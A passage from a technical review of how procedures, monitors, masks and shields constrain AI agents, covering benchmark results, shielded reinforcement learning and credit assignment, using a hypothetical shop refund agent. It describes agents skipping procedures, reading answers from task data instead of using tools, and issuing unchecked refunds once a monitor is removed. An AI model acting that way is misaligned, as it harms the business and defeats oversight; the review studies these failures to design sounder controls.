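| Know your business | +9 | +18 | +7.6 |
| Dangerous goods | +21 | −3 | +3.1 |
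| Content flagging | +1 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Order fulfilment | +7 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Aircraft inspection | −2 | +1 | −2.2 |
| Customer service | +12 | −6 | −3.4 |
| Email intent | +3 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Referral abuse, version 1 | −9 | −5 | −6.4 |
| Referral abuse, version 2 | −22 | −11 | −14.0 |
| Video classification | −16 | −18 | −21.6 |

One domain, traffic spoofing detection, strongly affects the overall results. In it, Ministral and DeepSeek achieved grounded success in only 6% and 9% of tasks with the procedure in the prompt, and in 64% and 68% with step-by-step release. Without that domain, the average change across the other eleven is a loss of 2 points, and Ministral's average gain per domain drops from about 6 points to little more than 1. The narrow intervals in the main results apply only to these 12 procedures. A company can't use them to predict the effect on a thirteenth, because the differences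 between domains are much larger than the intervals.

Performance improved most where agents had previously ignored much of the procedure. It fell most in procedures shaped like decision trees, a drop that Schabert and Peters attribute to the agent's inability to look ahead. The refund agent could have the same difficulty, since it will describe the damage to a kettle better in step two if it knows that step five treats water damage separately. Ministral, a weak model, also did worse on such procedures. Its grounded success fell from 60% to 38% in the second version of referral abuse and from 60% to 44% in video classification. These losses were measured on a few procedures, and a larger test could use Wang, Tang and colleagues' *SOP-Maze*, which draws 397 test cases from 23 complex business procedures.

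Agents also became more predictable, though less than one might expect from a design that fixes the order of instructions. The share of adherent runs on the most common path rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM. The other two models gained about 4.5 points, which could be chance. On dangerous goods, a simple sequence, GLM went from six different paths to one. Ministral's number of distinct paths rose by about half. Each model ran each task only once per design, so path consistency compares different cases within a domain. Some of the variation is legitimate, because a refund and an escalation should follow different paths.

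### What the adherence measure lets through

The adherence threshold is lenient and ignores order. If the expected tools are identify, look up, check and refund, a run that skips the check still counts as adherent because it calls three of the four. A run that refunds before checking counts too. The measure also ignores what the agent put into each call and whether it used the result. It can detect an agent that answers from the customer's message alone, but it would miss a refund issued without a prior check, which is the violation the shop most wants to prevent.

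When Schabert and Peters required agents to use every expected tool, the result reversed for two models, with adherence falling from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They caution against this stricter measure as well, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs. They inferred the list from correct runs with either the prompt or step-by-step release, and whichever method didn't supply the runs looked worse. Ungrounded answers dropped under every definition for Ministral, but for the stronger models the drop depended on the definition.

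Part of the effect is also built into the design. An agent that has to report each step before it sees the next can hardly jump to the last one. It could still report steps it never carried out, so the high adherence shows that the models mostly cooperated. The step-by-step version also included extra instructions, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success, and nobody has tested how much those helped.

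Schabert and Peters had to infer the expected tools for customer service and video classification from correct runs with the prompt, so one robustness check excludes these two domains. All four models then gain grounded success, Ministral by 8.8 points and DeepSeek by 5.0. This is less reassuring than it appears, because video classification is also the domain where step-by-step release did worst, and removing it would have raised the averages even if the adherence measure had been perfect.

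### What it costs to release one step at a time

Step-by-step release made a run 2.1 to 2.9 times as expensive and increased the time it took by about the same factor, because the agent makes more calls to the model and each call resends the conversation so far. The increase in cost would be smaller with providers that charge less for repeated text.

| Model and design | Grounded success | Cost per run | Time per run |
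|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, whole procedure | 61.0% | $0.004 | 7 s |
| Ministral, step by step | 67.5% | $0.010 | 17 s |
| Kimi, whole procedure | 85.5% | $0.021 | 37 s |
| Kimi, step by step | 83.8% | $0.044 | 81 s |

Schabert and Peters point out that when the models work step by step, a grounded success with Ministral costs about 3.5 times less than one with Kimi. But a company with Kimi could put the whole procedure in its prompt, and Ministral would then be only about 1.7 times cheaper per grounded success. In 100 cases, Kimi would cost $1.10 more and produce 18 more grounded successes, or about six cents per additional success. Few businesses would choose Ministral over that unless they needed the speed or had to run the model on their own machines.

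### A faulty procedure and a faulty tool

Releasing a procedure one step at a time leaves a record of each step's input and output, which can show where the procedure goes wrong. In pilot runs, the agent scored 14 points lower on the customer-service procedure when it received the steps one at a time than when the procedure was in the prompt. The records showed a fault in steps 9 and 10, where the agent decided whether a case was resolved or needed escalation. The text listed the conditions for escalation first, so the agent matched the case to those before considering whether the problem was already solved. Schabert and Peters gave the failed steps to another agent, which put the test for a resolved case first. This repair took less than a minute and reduced the gap to 4 points. A second fault in step 9 caused the remaining gap.

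If the whole procedure had been in the prompt, the same fault would have shown up only as a wrong final answer, and someone would have had to search the conversations for its cause. The repair also shows the weakness of releasing one step at a time. The agent makes errors by following badly ordered instructions that it could sometimes have worked around if it had seen the whole text.

The researchers corrected procedures in four domains this way before the main trial. They looked for faults only in the step-by-step records, not in the prompted runs, and tested the corrected procedures on the tasks that had exposed those faults. The corrected wording may therefore suit step-by-step release better than a company's own procedures would. Schabert also works at Amazon Web Services, part of the company that produced the benchmark.

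Similar records revealed a fault in a warehouse procedure, and the researchers left that procedure out of the trial. Its barcode-checking tool reported a match whenever the order number was even. This contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on the tool could score at most 59%. DeepSeek scored 45% with step-by-step release. With the prompt it scored 57%, but it ignored the tool and read the answer from the data supplied with the task, so the success rate alone would favor the agent that skipped the procedure.

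### The opposite result for weak models

SOPBench is a different benchmark from SOP-Bench and has a stricter test. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented its first version, with 663 tasks in five domains. An agent passes only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the right state and completes every required check before the action that depends on it, so an agent that issued a refund without the required check would fail.

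With every tool and rule in the domain available, GPT-4o passed 69% of these tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. Li and colleagues also tested the models with a shorter list containing only the requested action and the tools for verifying it. The models did better with the short list, and the difference was large for every model except GPT-4o. These models are now old, and the short list changed two things at once, removing both the other tools and the rules for the other actions. Compiling it also requires knowing what the customer wants. The shop could get the same effect by sorting requests at a choice point at the start and then offering only the relevant tools.

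Testing an agent only with cooperative users can also understate the benefit of enforcement, because most of the errors that a monitor would block won't appear. When a second model played a user who kept pressing for a forbidden action, GPT-4o's pass rate on healthcare tasks fell from 82% to 53%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 51% to 26%.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, used SOPBench to separate the effect of how a procedure is written from the effect of how the agent receives it. They compared three versions. The first was the benchmark's own prose. The second was a program that software generated from the same rules, which also specified how to verify each rule and which logins must come first. The third was the same program, but the model saw only the part it was working on. Six models attempted 125 banking tasks, with the following pass rates.

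| Model | Prose | Whole program | Current part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Rewriting the rules as a program helped or made no clear difference. Showing one part at a time helped the strongest models and badly hurt the two weakest, the reverse of what Schabert and Peters found. On banking alone, DeepSeek's gain from seeing one part at a time, with nine tasks won and one lost, is the only gain that chance can't easily explain. The evidence for DeepSeek and Qwen3.7-Plus is much stronger across all seven domains, where one of them won 58 tasks and lost 19, and the other won 75 and lost 31.

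The right response in 86 of the 125 tasks is to refuse, so the overall pass rate depends mostly on correct refusals. With one part visible at a time, DeepSeek refused correctly every time, so its 116 passes include only 30 of the 39 requests it should have carried out, or 77%. If nine in ten of the shop's customers have a valid request, the same agent would handle about 79% of cases correctly, not 93%. Completed work and correct refusals therefore need separate figures. In the ContrAgent trials, for instance, rules in the prompt made the agent safer mostly by making it refuse more.

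The two studies' "one step at a time" designs differ in how much bookkeeping the model must do. Schabert and Peters's server keeps track of the agent's place in the procedure, so the agent only has to do each step and report back. In Yu and colleagues' design, the model must run the program itself, using a bookkeeping tool with seven commands. It must start a routine, call another, return a verdict with evidence and pick up where it left off. The software records mistakes but doesn't block them. A weak model that struggles to follow ten pages of rules may also struggle with this bookkeeping, and Yu and colleagues found that their design helped only models that already kept track of their position without prompting.

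### A state machine for teaching a robot

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) shows how the benefit varies with the model. It describes an agent that helps a factory worker teach a robot arm to move objects. The worker speaks, and the agent picks one of six commands, such as starting or ending a demonstration. The commands must come in a set order.

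In one version, a single prompt described the order and the model had to keep track. In the other, one model call worked out what the worker wanted, code checked whether the current stage allowed it, and another model call wrote the reply. The researchers tested six models on 166 inputs that included normal sessions, confused workers, steps out of order, repeated demonstrations and attempts to trick the agent. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning. Added up over all five kinds of test, the agent chose the right action this often:

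| Model | Single prompt | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 61% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 73% | 90% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86% | 88% |

The most informative comparison is between the two runs of Qwen3 14B, because they use the same weights. The state machine raised the model's score by 17 points without reasoning and by 2 points, or three inputs out of 166, with reasoning. Apparently, the model can keep track of the procedure by itself when it reasons, so the state machine adds little.

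The 3B model gained little from the state machine. In the tests with repeated demonstrations, it chose the right action for 10 of 58 inputs with the prompt and 12 with the state machine. The state machine can reject a command that comes at the wrong time, but the model still has to work out what the worker meant, and the 3B model usually failed to do so. When workers were uncertain or made mistakes, it did worse with the state machine than with the prompt.

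Even among capable models, not all improved. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 54 to 48 correct actions in the repeated demonstrations. Garcia and colleagues relied on a human reviewer to judge the answers, and the state-machine version made two model calls per turn while the other version made one. The large differences are probably real, but differences of a few points aren't worth interpreting.

### When dividing the work doesn't help

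Some studies of "workflows" instead test whether dividing a task among several model calls improves the answer. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, compared a single agent with a workflow that a model designed for each question. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B with the same computing budget. The single agent scored higher on questions about long documents (48% against 40.5%) and financial filings (38% against 33%).

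With 200 questions in each comparison, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Neither loss is therefore conclusive, but both fit Guo and colleagues' explanation that dividing up these tasks uses part of the budget without making anything easier. Each task consists of one document and one question, so there is nothing to coordinate.

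Guo and colleagues then made the document tasks harder, so that the material no longer fitted into what the model can usefully read at once. The workflow scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%. They built these harder tasks to show where workflows help, and they say the result shows only that such a reversal can happen, not how often it does. The earlier result is more relevant to the refund agent, because its cases are short and splitting them among several specialists would gain little. The shop fixes the order of calls to prevent fraud, which neither comparison measures.

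### Agentless and the models that overtook it

Comparisons between fixed pipelines and freer agents can change within a year, as they did in software repair. SWE-bench asks a system to fix real bugs reported in open-source Python projects. In 2024, when most teams were building agents that explored the code freely, Xia, Deng and colleagues released Agentless, a fixed pipeline that narrows the search from files to functions to lines, writes several candidate fixes, then runs tests and picks one. It fixed 32% of the bugs in a 300-bug version of the benchmark, more than any open-source agent at the time, at about $0.70 per bug.

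The Agentless pipeline outperformed free agents because the models of 2024 were poor at deciding what to do next, and the pipeline never required them to. Free agents misused their tools, followed misleading results and compounded their mistakes over dozens of turns.

AI companies then trained models specifically to use tools over many turns. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini solved 39% of a human-checked set of SWE-bench problems inside Agentless and 61% with a set of tools for editing and debugging. The OpenAI set-up was private, so readers can't check that the budgets were equal, but the gap is large and the model was the same. A fixed pipeline limits performance in a way that a better model alone can't overcome, because if the first stage picks the wrong file, the later stages repair the wrong file. An agent in a loop can see the test fail and look elsewhere.

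### Why the results disagree

A constraint on action sequences relieves the model of keeping track of the procedure, but the model must still carry out each step. Capable models can now often keep track of a procedure from the prompt, so they gain little from the constraint. Middling models gain most, because they can carry out each step but lose their place between steps. Very weak models fail at the steps themselves, and they may perform worse than before if the design adds a task, as the bookkeeping tool did. This would explain why structure seems to benefit small models in one study and large ones in another.

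The structure of the task matters as much. Step-by-step release worked well on simple sequences that agents had been neglecting, but badly on decision trees. Fixed pipelines worked well as long as early mistakes were rare or the model could not have noticed them anyway.

The effect also depends on what the constraint withholds. Step-by-step release hides text the agent could have used, whereas a monitor or a mask blocks actions and can leave the whole procedure in view. Yu and colleagues tested a version between the two, which put the current part of the program first and kept the rest below it for reference. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 819 tasks, this achieved much of the improvement in refusals that came from showing the current part alone, though hiding the rest still added a little. Most of the benefit for a strong model therefore seems to come from drawing its attention to the present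 step. Nobody has yet tried this on the decision trees where Schabert and Peters saw their largest losses. If the inability to look ahead caused those losses, an agent that could see the later steps but still had to complete the present one first should avoid most of them.

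## Training an agent inside the constraint

Most of the performance comparisons above added a constraint to an already trained model. If an agent trains while the constraint is on, the constraint also shapes what it learns. The shop has reasons to care both how well that agent performs within the constraint and how it behaves without it. The constraint could stop applying if the monitor fails, if the shop adds a payment tool that the rules don't cover, or if the shop decides that a better agent no longer needs the rules.

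### Snake with and without the shield

The Snake study by Könighofer and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a shield. The simplest agent estimated Q values from a single feature, the distance to the next apple. It received 10 points for an apple, 50 for a win and -100 for a loss. After training with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained without the shield won 54.

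It is unclear from the paper whether the second agent also had a shield during those 100 games. Either way, the result is weak evidence about learning to avoid danger, because an agent that perceives only the distance to an apple can't learn to keep away from the other snake, however often it crashes.

The deep Q-learning agents allow a better test because they used a neural network that received the positions of the walls, both snakes and the apples. One of them played recklessly. It earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for winning, and lost 100 for losing and 50 for a tie. It could win by cutting off its opponent, so the large reward for winning gave it a reason to move close.

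The researchers trained this agent in four ways, for 270,000 steps each. One version had no shield, and another had an ordinary shield that blocked moves with a collision risk above 1%. The other two had what the paper calls an informed shield, which also deducted 100 points for every action it blocked. One of these used the 1% threshold and the other used 50%. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to 1%.

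| Training | Wins, shield removed | Average reward | Wins, shield on | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Ordinary shield (1%) | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Shield with penalties (1%) | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Shield with penalties (50%) | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the type of training made no clear difference. The largest gap, 19 wins, is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. With the shield removed, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the agent trained with an ordinary shield. Chance in the games can't explain that gap, but the table appears to describe one trained agent per row, and retraining might have produced somewhat different agents.

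The agent trained without a shield did as well as the others once it received one. It had earned less reward than any of the shielded agents during training, but those results are misleading on their own because they compare an agent working alone with agents helped by a shield.

The researchers also tested a more cautious agent, which earned points mainly by eating apples. Every 10,000 steps, they paused its training and ran 1,000 games without a shield. Training without a shield again led to higher rewards and fewer collisions in these tests, though the difference was smaller than for the reckless agent.

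### Why the agent doesn't learn about the danger

An agent that never experiences a danger gets no signal about it. Suppose the shop trains a new refund agent with a mask that hides the refund tool until the agent has checked the rules. All Q values start at 0. In suspicious cases, the agent learns to value "check" at −2 and "escalate" at −1 after the look-up, because the customer waits and the case usually ends with a human colleague. It has never tried a refund at this point, so that value is still 0. If the shop removes the mask, the agent will pay the suspected fraudster, because 0 is higher than −1.

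A neural network could make this worse, since it estimates the value of an untried action from its experience of similar ones. Because refunds after a successful check have often earned 10 points, the network may assign a high value to a refund without a check.

Penalties for blocked actions should correct this. If the shop deducts 50 points whenever the mask blocks a refund, and treats the penalty as the end of the case, one update with α = 0.1 changes the value from 0 to

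0 + 0.1 × (−50 − 0) = −5.

The refund now ranks below both permitted actions, although no money has left the shop. (How to divide credit after an override is a separate problem.)

In Snake, ordinary shielded training produced 172 fewer wins than training without a shield. Adding penalties recovered 78 of those wins at the 1% threshold and 43 at the 50% threshold. Könighofer and colleagues tentatively suggest that the agent receives the penalty too far ahead of the harm. The shield penalises a move that could lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes the crash.

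The two thresholds roughly test this explanation. A shield with a 50% threshold penalises only moves that will probably end in a collision, and these should usually be closer to the crash. If distance were the main problem, the agent trained with that shield should have learned more. It won 741 games, compared with 776 for the agent trained with the stricter shield. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the one expected. The cautious agent's results also count against the explanation, because penalties clearly reduced its collisions only with the strict threshold.

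Another possible cause is that a penalty covers only a single step. The agent learns that a move is bad without ever seeing the position that follows, so it can't learn how to escape it. Once the shield is gone, one mistake can take the agent into a position it has never experienced. This would explain why both kinds of penalty fell short, but not why the looser shield, which lets the agent into more risky positions, gave no better result.

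The size of the penalty may also matter. At the strict threshold, a move with a 2% risk of collision loses 100 points, as much as a lost game, although the expected loss from the collision is only about 2 points. Researchers could separate these causes by making the penalty proportional to the risk and by starting some training games in dangerous positions.

Penalties worked better in *CBF-RL* (2025), a study of robot control. Its safety filter uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from an unsafe state. Agents trained with the filter alone did well with it on but much worse without it. Agents trained with both the filter and a safety term in the reward still did consistently well across 1,000 random test environments after the researchers removed the filter. A penalty can therefore be enough in some tasks, but a designer has to test whether it is enough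 for a given task.

### Removing the shield while the agent keeps learning

The Snake agents had no chance to learn from their mistakes after losing the shield, but the agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) did. The paper used six tasks on small grids in which the agent couldn't see its full situation, such as crossing a field of traps without knowing exactly where it was. The shield used a partial model of the task to work out where the agent might be and which moves were safe from all those places.

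In some runs, the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 episodes (attempts at the task). They either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents kept learning up to 5,000 episodes. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
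|---|---|---|
| Never shielded | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always shielded | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield suddenly led to 1,867 violations, all in the last 4,000 of 5,000 episodes, or nearly one for every two of those episodes. Even so, these agents later broke the safety rule about half as often as agents that had never had a shield. With gradual removal, the agent occasionally experienced the result of a forbidden move while the shield still blocked most of the others, and a few dozen violations were apparently enough for it to adapt.

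This seems to contradict Snake, where agents trained without a shield were safer when no agent had one. Continued learning explains part of the difference. The tasks also differ in how easily an unshielded agent learns. Rewards are rare in the grid tasks, and many unshielded agents never learned to reach the goal, so they are a weak baseline. Shielded agents had already learned the task before they had to learn to avoid its dangers.

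### How a constraint speeds up learning

Carr and colleagues illustrate how a shield reduces search with the example of an agent that can enter one of three regions. The first is a dead end without rewards, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small risk of disaster. An untrained agent that chooses at random enters the second region in a third of its episodes. A shield closes the other two, so in every episode the agent learns about the region it should use.

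Shielded episodes can also last longer. In the field of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it received the reward before it had learned anything.

Danger can also make an unshielded agent too cautious. In a task where the agent had to reach the opposite corner while avoiding patrolling robots, one unshielded agent learned to stay in its starting corner. It lost a point for each step it waited and scored −100, while the best possible score was 991.

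Enforcing the safe moves worked better than only telling the agent which moves were safe. In the field of traps, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the shield's list of permitted moves as extra input. It still did far worse than a shielded agent that received only basic observations. An agent has to learn how to use such a list, while a mask restricts its moves from the first step.

Jansen and colleagues measured the effect of their probabilistic shields in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agent gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for collecting them all. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 when a ghost catches it. The results are averages from 300 training episodes.

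| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield's ten-step lookahead was too short to prevent three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's average score from −186 to 420 and its success rate from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings had little further effect.

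The researchers recorded all these scores with the shield on and didn't test the agents without it, so the scores combine what the agents learned with the effect of the shield's interventions. In Snake, those interventions alone were enough for an agent trained without a shield to match the others. The Pac-Man figures don't show whether the same would have happened there.

Measuring progress by episodes can also exaggerate the gain from the shield. In 100 episodes among the traps, a random agent gets about 1,200 steps of experience without the shield and about 4,700 with it. Könighofer and colleagues plotted their training results by steps because counting episodes would have favoured the shield.

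These early studies used small simulated worlds. The field of traps has only 37 states, and the largest of the six grid tasks has about 6,000. More recent shielding experiments also report faster learning, though often in similar worlds. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an unshielded agent learned to cross slippery ground beside lava fairly well but kept falling in throughout training. In the world with an adversary, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture effectively, while the shielded one quickly learned to reach the goal. The results are averages of five runs, and again the shielded agent was not tested with the shield removed. The software can still handle only small state spaces.

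*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Shielded methods did better than unshielded ones when records were scarce, because a learner with few records can't estimate the value of each action accurately. With enough records, both reached similar average performance, so the shield mainly reduced the number of records needed.

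### When the constraint blocks the best behaviour

A shield that reduces search can also block behaviour the agent should have found, as Snake's 1% threshold did with the slightly risky apples. With the strict shield on, the reckless agent never lost any of the final games through a collision. Each version failed to win 75 to 94 games, all because an opponent finished its own apples first. A looser shield could win back at most those games, and it would lose others through crashes.

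A time limit can make the loss much larger. In a task called Refuel, Carr and colleagues had a rover cross a six-by-six grid with limited fuel and uncertain movements. The shield made the rover turn back and recharge whenever it risked moving too far from a station, so it might need several attempts before its movements went well enough to reach the goal. In very short episodes, it never reached the goal. An unshielded rover risked running out of fuel but often reached the goal in under 13 steps, so it scored higher. With longer episodes, the shielded rover had time for more attempts and the disadvantage disappeared.

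The unshielded rover's higher score depends on the penalty for failure. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, while running out of fuel ended the episode without a deduction. If the gamble succeeded six times in ten, it would earn 6 points per episode on average, compared with none for the shielded rover. If running out of fuel also deducted C points, the average would be 6 − 0.4C, and the gamble would be worthwhile only if C were below 15. When a task has a short deadline and no penalty for accidents, almost any safety rule will lower the score.

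Jansen and colleagues propose loosening the shield temporarily when the agent stops making progress. Their software lowers the threshold δ slightly, which allows somewhat riskier actions, and restores it once progress resumes. Changing δ requires no new calculation because the risks are already in a table. The shop would need to limit this loosening, since a fraudster could stall a case until the shield relaxed.

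*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter that is permissive enough doesn't lower the performance an agent eventually reaches. In experiments on two tasks, with five training runs each, a filter with strict guarantees prevented every violation. The theorem doesn't cover the speed of learning, which the paper leaves for later work, or the shop's outright ban on replacements, which isn't permissive in the required sense.

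### From a fixed pipeline to a free agent

Language-model agents can also train inside a fixed procedure and leave it later. Agentless, the pipeline for software repair, fixed the order of a model's steps at run time. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar pipeline to train a model. The model learned to repair bugs and to write tests that reproduce them, in each case by finding the relevant file and then editing it.

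The pipeline makes it easier to reward the right work. A free agent may take dozens of steps before a test shows whether its repair works, and it is hard to tell from that one result which step was responsible. In the pipeline, the model completes each stage in a single answer. During reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues trained only the editing stage and gave a repair 1 point if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise.

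Inside the pipeline, the finished model fixed 60.4% of the 500 human-checked bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then trained it on 5,016 recorded runs of a free agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after which it fixed 48.6% when run as a free agent.

The higher of these two scores came from many attempts per bug, so the gap doesn't show that leaving the pipeline hurts performance. The model wrote 40 repairs and 40 tests for each bug, and software selected the best repair. With one repair and one test per bug, the pipeline fixed 48.0%, almost the same as the free agent's single attempt. The free agent found a correct repair for 74.0% of the bugs in ten attempts, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%.

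Yang and colleagues also trained the original base model on the free agent's runs to see what the earlier training contributed. After training on 100 runs, the pipeline-trained model performed as well as the base model did after all 5,016, using 48 times less data measured in tokens.

The pipeline was not the only cause of this saving. The first stage of training used about 150 billion tokens, about 80 billion of them from synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents using tools. A model that had completed only this stage matched the fully trained one after 200 runs. The later stages seem to have helped more with long tasks. The fully trained model was still solving additional bugs after 70 turns, while the base model gained little after about 50.

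Without any training on free runs, the model did worse as a free agent after reinforcement learning than just before it. Yang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had fitted the model too closely to the pipeline's format. Training on a modest number of free runs removed this disadvantage.

The recovery was probably quick because finding and repairing a bug requires much the same skills inside and outside the pipeline. The model mainly had to learn a new way of working. A refund agent that has never seen what happens after an improper refund faces a harder problem when it leaves its shield, because it has no relevant training to transfer.

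*Kimi-Dev* shows that training in a fixed pipeline can prepare a model to work more freely, but it doesn't show that a good free agent needs such training. In the paper's comparison, the much smaller gpt-oss-20b fixed 60.7% of the bugs as a free agent in OpenAI's internal set-up.

### Keep the shield, or prepare for its absence

If the shop intends to keep its monitor, an agent that depends on it is usually acceptable. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may perform poorly without the filter it trained with, but doesn't treat this as a problem when the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes the filter part of the world in which its robots learn. The simulator carries out the filtered actions, and the reward has no extra terms for the filter's changes. The shop should treat the monitor as part of the agent, because if it loosens a rule or adds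 a tool, it is deploying a combination it hasn't trained or tested.

The choice of training method also depends on where the agent trains. With real customers, the shield has to be on during training because every violation costs money. In a simulation, violations cost nothing, and the Snake results support training without the shield and adding it at deployment. That method won 913 games with the shield working and 870 with it removed. Ordinary shielded training won 906 and 698, so it was about as good with the shield working but much worse without it.

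That advice won't suit tasks where an unshielded agent rarely reaches the goal. For those tasks, the grid experiments support starting with a shield and removing it gradually while the agent keeps learning, preferably in simulation. Designers can also use data to adjust a shield during training, although *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this involves trade-offs between safety and exploration.

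Before the shop removes the monitor, it should test the agent without it, using simulated payments and simulated customers who try to get refunds they aren't owed. The record of refused calls can reveal a problem before that test. If the agent still proposes refunds without a check in 5% of cases, the monitor is blocking them and the agent hasn't learned to avoid them. A mask leaves no such record, because the agent can't propose a call that is hidden from it.

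A language model might depend less on its monitor than a Snake agent does on its shield. The Snake network started with no information about collisions, while a language model has already been trained on text about fraud before it handles refunds. But further training can change how the model uses what it learned, so a shop that keeps training its agent behind the monitor should repeat the test without the monitor after each round.

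## Crediting the right action when a rule intervenes

An agent that trains behind a monitor can't always carry out the action it chose. For example, the refund agent might propose a refund, and the monitor might escalate the case instead. If a colleague then settles the case well, the training software has to credit the result to either the refund or the escalation. That decision affects what the agent proposes later, and it matters most if the monitor fails.

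### Three actions, one of them forbidden

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions, A, S and F, and a rule forbids F. The agent keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher scores higher probabilities. The scores start equal, so each action has a probability of 1/3.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for training language models by reinforcement learning, adjust the policy directly instead of estimating Q values. After a reward r, the score of each action i changes by

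α × r × (c(i) − π(i)).

Here π(i) is the probability of action i, α is the step size, and c(i) is 1 for the credited action and 0 for the others. With α = 1 and a reward of 1, the scores change as follows.

| What happens | Credit goes to | A | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mask hides F and the agent chooses A | A | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| The agent chooses F and the software carries out S | F | −1/3 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
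| The agent chooses F and the software carries out S | S | −1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |

With the mask, A and S each have a probability of 1/2. The agent learns to prefer A to S but learns nothing about F.

If the software replaces a forbidden action F with a permitted action S but still credits F with the reward, the agent learns to propose F. That credit is accurate while the override works, because choosing F does lead to the reward for S. But if the override fails, the agent will carry out F more often than it would have at the start.

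Crediting S avoids this but distorts the comparison between A and S. The software carries out S whenever the agent chooses S or F, which is two-thirds of the time, although the agent's own policy gives S a probability of one-third. If A and S always earn 1 point, the average update to (A, S, F) is (0, 1/3, −1/3), so S becomes more likely relative to A even though both earn the same reward.

The usual correction is an importance ratio, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes as a common technique for samples from a different policy. It multiplies each update by the probability that the agent's policy gives the action, divided by the probability that the action actually occurs. The ratio is 1 for A and (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2 for S. The average update becomes (1/9, 1/9, −2/9), so A and S gain equally.

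F's score still falls, although the agent has never seen what F does. If A and S each lost 1 point instead, F's score would rise by 2/9. No ratio can correct this, because F never takes place. The update in effect treats F as an action that earns 0, so a run of bad results from permitted actions would push the agent towards the forbidden one.

### Invalid action masking

A mask avoids the problem if the training update uses the same restricted probabilities that the agent used to choose the action. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed why this is mathematically sound. A mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative constant and leaves the other scores alone. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy-gradient theorem applies to the masked policy. F's score gets no update because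 the derivative of a constant is zero. In a neural network, however, all the scores depend on shared weights, so F's score can still drift as the network learns about A and S.

They tested masks in μRTS, a simplified strategy game. The agent earned a point for harvesting a resource and another for returning it to base. At each step it had to pick a unit to command. Usually only two squares held a valid unit, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. Some agents had a mask that hid most invalid choices. Others could choose anything and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for an invalid choice. The table gives the average score over four runs at the end of training.

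| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask in choice only | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

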